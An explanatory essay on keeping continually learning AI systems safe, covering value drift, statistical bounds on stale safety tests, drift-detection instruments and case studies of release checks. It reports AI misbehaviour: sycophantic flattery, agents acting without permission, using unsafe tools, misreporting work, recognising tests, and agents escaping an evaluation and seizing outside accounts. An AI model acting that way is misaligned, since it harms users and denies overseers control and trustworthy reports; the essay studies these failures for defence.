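Unlike a paperclip machine, CodeBot has many values, some of them vague. Its developer wants it to be helpful, honest and careful, and these aims can conflict. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how an agent might respond through *value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to see existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians, for example, may start with the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This kind of reasoning can extend concern to animals, but an extreme version could recommend mass killing to end suffering.

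An agent might reflect like this when its aims conflict, and it might settle the conflict by ranking one aim above another. It might also reflect when people have no clear preferences for it to follow, or when its beliefs change. For example, if a model valued conscious welfare and then concluded that consciousness doesn't exist, it would have to work out what, if anything, it still valued.

Developers may also encourage an AI system to reflect on its values. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine the values set out there and genuinely endorse them, and that it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree.

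One objection is that an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, so the agent will have practice in questioning goals, though this questioning may not extend to its most basic aims. If it does, lasting memory would preserve the agent's conclusions, and the agent would change deliberately as well as through the drift described earlier.

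Goal preservation and value revision may be compatible. Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions. To turn "be helpful and avoid harm" into a single function, CodeBot would have to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of help. It would make that decision using its present judgement, and might then try to preserve the result. On this view, developers would have the best chance of correcting a system's values early, before those values are settled.

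Readable reasoning and memory would help, because a monitor could notice a worrying conclusion before the system acted on it. Good character training might also keep reflection from overturning the values the developer intended. But these arguments are mostly theoretical. Experiments on self-modifying agents have measured performance in programming, reading and mathematics, so they provide little evidence about how such a system would revise its values.

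### Models that help build their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around a model. Zhang and colleagues imagine later systems that could rewrite their own training scripts to produce a new underlying model, but they did not attempt this because it would take a lot of computation and add complexity. A similar loop, with people involved, can form at an AI company if a model writes the software that trains or tests its successor and so helps determine what that successor will be like. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code themselves by February 2026.

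If people supervise the work and decide whether to release the result, this loop is slower and more closely controlled than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which accepted changes without human approval. Still, a fault could pass from one generation to the next. If the model tends to overlook one kind of security hole, it may write code that contains the hole and tests that miss it.

Human approval protects against this only if reviewers have time to find what the model missed. Suppose careful review of one engineer's daily output takes 45 minutes. If AI raised that output tenfold, an equally careful review would take seven and a half hours, and engineers would need AI to help with it. Zhang and colleagues list AI judges as one possible form of oversight, but warn that every form raises problems of scale and reliability. A reviewer built on the same model may also miss the same errors.

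## How long does a safety test stay valid?

A developer who reviews every update still has to decide when the last full safety test is too old to rely on. If each update changes the system only slightly, a short calculation shows how quickly the old result becomes less reliable.

### A bound for a month of updates

Suppose CodeBot passes 3,000 independent safety tests without a failure. As before, this puts its failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If it then updates its weights every five hours, the fastest pace Jackson and colleagues reported for Cursor's Composer, it will have updated 144 times after 30 days.

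The calculation needs a measure of how far an update moves the probabilities of CodeBot's answers. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a finite set of possible answers, the definition in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) amounts to

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max<sub>A</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|,

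where *A* can be any group of answers. If an update cuts the chance of a refusal from 99.00% to 98.99% and gives the difference to one harmful answer, the distance is 0.01%.

The unsafe answers to a prompt are one such group, so an update can't change their total probability by more than the distance for that prompt. The failure rate is an average over prompts, so it can't change by more than the average distance. If *r*<sub>n</sub> is the failure rate after *n* updates and *d* is the most that the average distance can be for any one update, adding up the changes gives

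*r*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *r*<sub>0</sub> + *nd*.

With *d* at 0.01%, the bound after a month is 0.1% + 144 × 0.01% = 1.54%, about 15 times the bound from the original test, even though each update looked negligible.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that every update makes unsafe answers more likely. If updates raised and lowered the failure rate at random, they would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about √144 × 0.01, or 0.12 percentage points. But if users keep rewarding CodeBot for refusing less, the updates will tend to raise the failure rate.

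The bound also holds only for the kinds of prompt in the test, in the same proportions. Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 asks for malware. An update could make CodeBot 10 percentage points more likely to comply with those requests and still move the average by only 0.01 percentage points. A developer who cares about malware therefore needs a separate test and limit for it.

A change in what users ask can make a test out of date even if the model never changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they meet a set standard of reliability. In one test, requests outside the system's intended scope rose from about 6% of traffic in the original evaluation to 30%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, fell to 75%. Correcting for the new mix of requests restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests.

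A new round of tests resets the bound. To keep it at or below 0.2%, CodeBot's developer would have to repeat the 3,000 tests after every ten updates, or about every two days, for a total of 15 rounds in the month, including the original one. Each round has up to a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse than the limit, so the chance of at least one mistake across the 15 rounds could exceed 50%. For the developer to be 95% confident in all 15 results, the model would have to pass about 5,700 tests in each round.

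Those passes must also be independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that a few clean results per prompt are weak evidence of safety in sustained use. A model that fails on a prompt 60% of the time will still pass three independent attempts in a row about one time in 16, so trying 1,000 prompts three times each is not equivalent to running 3,000 separate tests.

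### How much real updates change

The 0.01% figure is invented, and the available measurements are much larger. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained models on narrow subjects and counted how many of their multiple-choice answers on other subjects changed. A model that always picks its highest-scoring option gives that option a probability of 1, so the share of changed answers equals the average total variation distance.

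Ordinary LoRA updates that trained the two main models on medicine, law or a news-filing rule changed 8% to 33% of their decisions on other subjects. The filing rule put science and technology stories under business, which was always option C. The models partly learned to prefer the letter C, and most of the unintended changes were to that letter. The side effects of the medical and legal updates were harder to notice because overall accuracy on other subjects moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though 7% to 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

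A five-hour update to Composer may be much smaller. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changed 0.8% to 2.0% of decisions outside the training task in models with seven and eight billion parameters. This training is closer to Cursor's method, although Composer learns from users' reactions. Cursor's account includes no comparable figure for a single update.

Confirming that an update had changed only 0.01% of decisions would be hard. Usama and Qadir found that rerunning an unchanged model in different batches altered 0.4% to 1.2% of its choices, so their method can't certify a limit much below 1%. Even without that noise, showing that a change was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 comparisons that all found no difference, ten times as many trials as CodeBot's safety test. Each comparison is cheaper than a safety trial because nobody has to judge whether the answers are safe, but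 repeating the safety test may still be a better use of the money.

Developers can limit an update's unintended effects. Usama and Qadir penalized the updated model during training for departing from the old model's choices on unlabelled prompts in the format users would send. For one model, this cut the filing rule's effect on other subjects from 21.8% of decisions to 1.6%, without weakening the intended change. After four different updates in a row, ordinary training had changed 19% of decisions outside all four subjects in one model and 41% in the other. With the penalty, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

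Like the CodeBot bound, their guarantee for a series of updates adds up the limits for each update. If each update may change 5% of decisions, the guarantee becomes useless after about 20 updates, which Cursor could ship in just over four days. The guarantee also counts improvements outside the declared subject as unwanted changes. They could not certify any update for open-ended chat, because rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of 11% to 21% of replies.

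### Testing possible paths

Testing every version becomes impractical if each user's copy learns separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how copies may change over time, both to map the kinds of behaviour a system can develop and to forecast how a particular copy will change.

Evaluators would do this mapping in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that simulates long use. They could write the sequence of tasks themselves, use simulated people who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its next step. At regular intervals they would pause the system's learning to test its abilities and tendencies. Otherwise, the system could learn from the tests.

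For CodeBot, evaluators might run 200 copies through six simulated months of programming and pause each one after every 20 sessions. They would see how many copies had started helping with malware, when, and after what work. Some copies could work with simulated attackers, to show how much effort is needed to make a safe copy unsafe.

Developers could then use the records to train a *predictive monitor*. It would forecast a copy's later behaviour from its present state and the inputs it will probably receive, with an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. If the monitor gives each of 100 copies a 10% chance of becoming unsafe, about ten of them should become unsafe. A developer could pause a copy with a bad forecast before it harmed anyone, whereas an ordinary output filter can act only after the copy produces a bad answer.

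Parts of this already exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. The memory experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, described earlier, used a similar pause. Neither predicts how an assistant will behave after months of work. A system may also behave differently in a sandbox if it recognises the simulation.

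### Small differences and hidden end states

Forecasting assumes that similar copies with similar experiences will stay similar. This assumption can fail. Meteorologists, for example, understand the equations for weather well, but tiny errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until a long-range forecast is useless.

Suppose the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubles every ten sessions. A difference of one part in a million will reach full size after about 20 doublings, or 200 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 100 sessions. The initial difference could be as small as one copy retrieving a note that the other missed, which leads to different code, feedback and notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such sensitivity plausible in learning systems but do not demonstrate it.

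A sandbox can also miss a stable end state, which mathematicians call an *attractor*. The standard example is a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns. If it starts near one pattern, it settles there without revealing the others. CodeBot's memory could work similarly. If its early notes describe careful work, CodeBot may retrieve them, work carefully and save more notes like them. A copy that starts with a few successful shortcuts could settle just as firmly into taking shortcuts.

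Even if all 100 simulated copies end up careful, the same statistical rule as before means that up to 3% of copies in similar use could end up in a different state. Attackers increase this risk because they can search for the unusual sequence that leads there. One pair of diverging copies, or one copy with a new end state, proves that the problem exists, but no number of good runs can rule it out. Random variation may move a system out of a bad state, while users who approve of its behavior may keep it there.

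Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four ways to design systems that are easier to forecast:

- *Contractive update rules* bring copies closer together when they receive the same inputs. If each session shrinks the gap by 10%, only about 1% of it remains after 44 sessions. The drawback is that the effects of earlier experience fade too, which may not suit an assistant that people want to remember them.
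- Developers can choose what a system seeks out. Rewarding curiosity exposes more of its possible behaviour in a sandbox but increases its sensitivity to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprise makes it steadier, but may trap it in a bad end state.
- *Gated adaptation* stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable.
- *Circuit breakers* pause learning or roll it back when a monitor can no longer predict the system or sees it heading into unfamiliar territory.

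Output filters, which some people think are sufficient, may miss an ability that the system has only just learned. Others point out that developers already test fine-tuned and deliberately attacked versions, but those tests don't account for what a particular copy has experienced and what it is likely to encounter next. Traditional research on learning systems tests every task after each step, which is impractical for a general assistant with a separate copy for each user. Although users can already build agents that nobody tested before release, path testing could help show what those agents may do.

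The most serious objection is that every general-purpose learning system may be unpredictable in these ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is possible and say only experiments can settle it. If it proves true, developers would still find some dangers in sandboxes, but they would have to rely more on short learning periods and frequent retesting.

### An instrument for detecting drift

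Whichever approach a developer chooses, someone has to distinguish real changes in a model from noise. In October 2026, Kaplan published a method for detecting *disposition drift*, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The method is to ask two versions of a model the same questions and compare how often each gives the aligned answer.

Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline access its task didn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question had six wordings, for 180 probes per subject. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate language model classified the replies.

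The noise baseline comes from the comparison of unchanged models mentioned earlier, in which every version answered every probe twice. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

The instrument can usually detect a change in self-interest of about three points in Qwen3.5-9B when that model reasons before answering, but the change has to be about 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, it has to be 11 to 23 points. The instrument would probably miss CodeBot's worst-case drift of 1.44 points in a month. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so even under the best of these conditions, CodeBot's developer would need roughly 150 questions instead of 30 to detect that drift.

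Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that gave the harmful advice mentioned earlier. The table shows the change in aligned answers about self-interest, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far Qwen moved internally along a direction associated with seeking power, as a percentage of how far it moved when all the training answers were harmful.

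| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | Not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the instrument did not detect the drift until nine-tenths of the training answers were harmful. In another experiment, where 75% of the answers were harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide about four-fifths of the drift. The reasoning was usually aligned, so the model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, which may explain why they mainly changed the model's direct answers. If a developer tests CodeBot with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money, they can't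 rely on the test result.

A tester who looked only at a single overall score could also have missed the change. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the average changed by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points. These experiments used two small models and deliberately harmful data. Kaplan did not test a commercial provider's updates or a model that hides drift on purpose.

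### Setting limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring deployed systems to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and retesting them automatically if they move too far. Usama and Qadir have demonstrated such a limit for multiple-choice decisions. This approach remains unproven for a general assistant's conversations.

Another approach limits the weights directly. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region *T* around the current weights in which every possible setting meets a chosen requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update *u* would take the weights θ outside the region, the method moves them back to a nearby point inside it:

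θ′ = Π<sub>T</sub>(θ + *u*).

The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so nobody has to retest that requirement after each update. Finding the largest safe region is impractical, so the method approximates it with simpler shapes. A system that must meet several requirements has to stay where their safe regions overlap, which may leave little room for learning.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues demonstrated the method on small image-recognition tasks, hate-speech classification and adaptation to new languages. They checked each requirement on a sample of data, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee also covers only what the developer can express as a score. For example, it could cover a requirement that CodeBot's accuracy stay above 90% on a fixed set of malware requests, but not a general instruction such as "don't help criminals".

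A developer also has to choose a baseline for measuring drift. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference instead of the previous version, much as the FDA recommends keeping the original device in the comparison. To replace the reference, a developer would test the new one against the old and add the permitted loss to a running total. Lonkar also recommends checking the grader for every update, because a new writing style might earn higher marks without better work. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, not on a real agent.

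### Logs and reasons to retest

The Oxford piece also calls for detailed logs of what a system learned after release. Logs can help an engineer trace a fault, but they don't show whether behaviour has become less safe. Public records often don't even show which model is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers. All nine used versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each changeable name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety evaluation.

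A rule can require retesting after a known change or after a measured one. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists retraining, replaced sensors, new tools, new kinds of user and accidents among the reasons to check a system again. A developer can apply this list without detecting drift. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that an update need not restart the whole evaluation. CodeBot's developer could reuse the test questions and scoring rules, but would need new evidence about the changed model's answers. Even so, if a rule required retesting after every weight change, the developer would have to retest every five hours.

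Abraham and Bucknall propose combining three triggers: changes in capability, in behaviour and in the system's components. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for the behavioural part:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>t+1</sub>(*x*)].

Here *g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the type of action that version *t* takes on request *x*, such as answering, refusing or asking a person for help. If *D* is 2%, someone can inspect the requests behind that 2%. But *D* stays at zero if CodeBot answers the same requests as before and the code it writes is now insecure.

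Monitoring may also be too slow. *Available Guardrails* reports that 2,000 monitoring probes detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift in the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes. Retesting on fixed dates or after a set number of updates is cruder, but it doesn't depend on noticing the change first.

### Checking the mechanisms inside

A developer could check whether the parts of the model that produce refusals still work, instead of sampling thousands of answers. The Oxford piece argues that if researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features responsible for refusing, they could check those features after every update. They might find damage before it affected the model's answers.

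Kaplan's results support the idea that internal readings can give early warning. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's internal reading had moved 71% of the full shift, although its answers still looked normal with reasoning on. But the reading was a poor guide to whether a change was harmful. Training on correct medical advice moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers about self-interest less aligned. On some traits, two training runs on the same data could also differ by up to about 20% of the full shift.

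Internal monitoring has detected change in small open models, but its readings do not confirm that a refusal mechanism has survived. The Oxford piece acknowledges that researchers lack mature methods for following such mechanisms through repeated updates. Outside evaluators usually can't see inside commercial models. A developer who can has good reason to rerun the behavioural tests after an unusual internal reading, but can't yet justify skipping them because the readings look normal.

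## Do release checks catch harmful updates?

Developers run behavioural tests before most updates, and a few of the results are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of updates that passed their checks and then made the product worse. In 2026, OpenAI held back a model because of its test results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked ChatGPT updates at the time. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones into one candidate model. The company ran standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding on the candidate, and experienced staff talked to it. Safety tests, which mostly covered misuse by malicious users, could block the release. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, but none of these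 checks measured sycophancy.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings and penalised it for thumbs-down ones. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* in the total reward and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply leads by

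0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

Honesty scores higher than flattery as long as *w* is below one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight would both pass if tested separately, with honesty ahead by 0.08 each time. Together they bring *w* to 0.4, and flattery scores higher by 0.04.

OpenAI's tests of the combined model gave generally good results, and users in the A/B test liked it. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and the model had just been trained on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval, so the A/B test was a poor check for this fault.

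Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. One Reddit user said it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a partial fix, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy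 in GPT‑4o*, so a few days were enough to expose a great many of them.

OpenAI promised to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes offer volunteers an early "alpha" version. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle.

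Outsiders can check the promise about disclosure. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, reported safety tests comparing the model's versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) came out on 7 October, the day Luna reached ChatGPT. It gives a much fuller public account than the GPT-4o update received, covering hallucinations, mental health, obedience to restrictions and deception of users, among other things.

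### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse even though its models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much programmers would mind the worse results. Fortune (2026) described the change as quiet, while Anthropic pointed out that its changelog listed it. The program showed users a notice and let them choose high effort again, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days.

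Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March. Its servers temporarily keep a processed copy of a conversation so that they don't have to process all of it again with every message. They delete the copy after an hour without activity, so resuming a long session after that takes more time and computation. To reduce this work, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a programming error repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their saved copy, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

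The last change was a length rule in the standing instructions, which Anthropic released with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Under the rule, the model was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but Anthropic removed the rule four days after release because it had made the model's code worse.

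Of the three, the caching bug raises the most doubt about release checks. It got past human and automated code review, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were using a different build from the public one. Even when engineers tested the public build, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

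The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic called this a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in a blog post that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he prompted more in them than in new ones. A test suite that opens a new session for every task would never find this bug, however many tasks it contained.

### Why the causes were hard to separate

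The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for 12 days, when a programmer could have been affected by both, one or neither, depending on their settings and whether they left sessions idle. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but the assistant remained forgetful in old sessions for three more days, so the fix could easily have looked like a failure. Six days after the bug was gone, the length rule caused a new decline while people were also getting used to a new model.

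From the outside, this looked like a general and inconsistent loss of quality. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Finding the cause of the caching bug took more than a week.

Anthropic later removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation revealed that the length rule had lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

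A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks and an update lowers that to 67%. Testers who give each version a separate random set of tasks need nearly 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a few hundred may still be too few.

Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty caching code. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that better models could improve release checks, but the test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms in routine use.

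Nobody has established how much worse Claude Code became overall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Another security company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's figures don't show a large decline, but they don't contradict TrustedSec's because Veracode compared models rather than versions of the harness.

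### What users' session records added

Claude Code stores a record of each session on the user's computer, which let one heavy user measure the decline. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

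The most useful measure was how many files Claude read per edit. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing anything.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These numbers are much better evidence than a complaint that the assistant "feels" less intelligent, and anyone with the session files can calculate them without judging the code. Other figures in the analysis are weaker evidence. A script for catching evasive phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user had written the script in response to those phrases.

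The analysis attributed the problem to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that this change affected only the display, not the amount of reasoning. Claude had written the analysis from the user's data, and Cherny suggested that the missing text had misled it. He pointed instead to two changes to default settings. Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to think since 9 February, and had worked at medium effort since early March. At that stage he still defended medium effort as the best balance for most users.

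InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for the causes Anthropic later confirmed. The dates fit less well. Most of the fall in reading came before the lower effort setting arrived on 4 March, and the records stop on 1 April, before the length rule existed. Anthropic's postmortem therefore does not explain the February decline. The new thinking mode may have caused it, but the baseline is also unreliable, since the weekly figure was 21.8 reads per edit at the end of January and 6.3 a week later. The later figures are harder to interpret too, because in March the user went from running at most three sessions at a time to sometimes ten or more, spread over ten projects.

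So the records correctly showed that Claude was behaving differently, but the explanation in them was at least partly wrong. Evidence of a change is still valuable to a company whose own tests show nothing unusual. Anthropic credits its eventual diagnosis to users who sent feedback through the program or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The public explanation came about seven weeks after the effort setting was lowered.

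### Anthropic's server faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar earlier episode, in which three bugs affected the company's servers in August and September 2025. The model's weights were again unchanged, and the complaints were again confusing.

A routing error on 5 August sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August a routine change to how requests were spread across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A separate fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

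The remaining bug could make the system discard the most probable next word. Since December 2024, a workaround for a related problem had been accidentally suppressing it. In August, engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

Anthropic was already running benchmarks and releasing changes to small "canary" groups first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Afterwards, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems.

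Those measures did not prevent the Claude Code decline seven months later. Tests of the live servers may have missed the new faults because they arose in the harness and did not affect customers who called the models directly. The 2026 reforms address the problem more directly. More of Anthropic's staff will use the exact public build, and the company will run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Changes that might make the assistant less capable will also get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout.

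### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI called off the launch because the model was better at completing complex tasks but less reliable when explaining what it had done. It also sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression.

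OpenAI was in a much better position to notice this than it had been with GPT-4o, because it already had a test for the behaviour that got worse and an earlier result to compare with. Before releasing the previous model in the line, GPT-6 Astra, it had tested how well the model respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope, and found that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay is also consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch, though the company may have had other reasons for it.

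Stopping the release left open how the model should behave. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up before the job is done. But a model that tries to get past every obstacle will sometimes get past one that its user put there on purpose. If OpenAI tested only for staying within limits, however, it could end up with an assistant that stops and asks about everything. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was still hard to find.

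A release check also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during laboratory testing. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, took over outside accounts and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Regressions that OpenAI found and released

Two later updates show that finding a regression doesn't always stop a release. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new version of GPT-6 Luna, meant to answer more briefly and flatter less. According to Infobae, OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model.

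Scores on health tests fell too. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8. On a mental health test, it fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error of the new score was about 0.97 points, so if the old score was equally precise, chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

OpenAI may have judged that less flattery was worth these losses, which would be understandable after April 2025. But according to Infobae, the specialist site Mixed noted that the announcement included no comparative results on flattery, so readers could see the losses but couldn't check the benefit.

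The other example is GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November together with GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says testing showed that the two models were easier to talk into giving forbidden help, so the company adjusted what they refuse. This is how a release check is supposed to work, although Mowshowitz thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem. The models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI released them anyway. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company evidently treats it as a matter of degree.

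GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so the two models' similar scores on most other alignment tests are less reassuring than they look.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What changed | What the release checks did | Who noticed | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, partly trained on user ratings | Tests and user trial missed it; some testers were uneasy | Users and OpenAI | 3 days from full release, plus 1 to complete |
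| Claude's servers, August 2025 | Routing and word-selection software | Benchmarks and canary groups missed it | Users | 8 to 30 days to the first fix for each bug |
| Claude Code, lower effort | A default setting | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code, caching bug | Handling of old reasoning | Code review, tests and staff use missed it | Users | 15 days |
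| Claude Code, length rule | Standing instructions | Weeks of tests missed it | Anthropic, in broader tests after release | 4 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A new model version | Alignment tests caught it | OpenAI | Never released |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | A new model version | Tests caught it, and OpenAI released it | OpenAI | Not reversed at release |

The checks worked where the developer had a suitable test for the behaviour that got worse. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, and Anthropic's tests did not catch a problem that appeared when a session resumed after an hour's break. Running the same tests more times would not have helped in either case. Taking OpenAI's uneasy testers seriously would have helped, as would having more of Anthropic's engineers use the version of the product that customers had.

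The size of a change was a poor guide to how much checking it needed. Two short sentences about length harmed Claude Code, and so did one default setting. A rule that required full testing only for new weights would have allowed Anthropic to ship all three of its harness changes without that testing.

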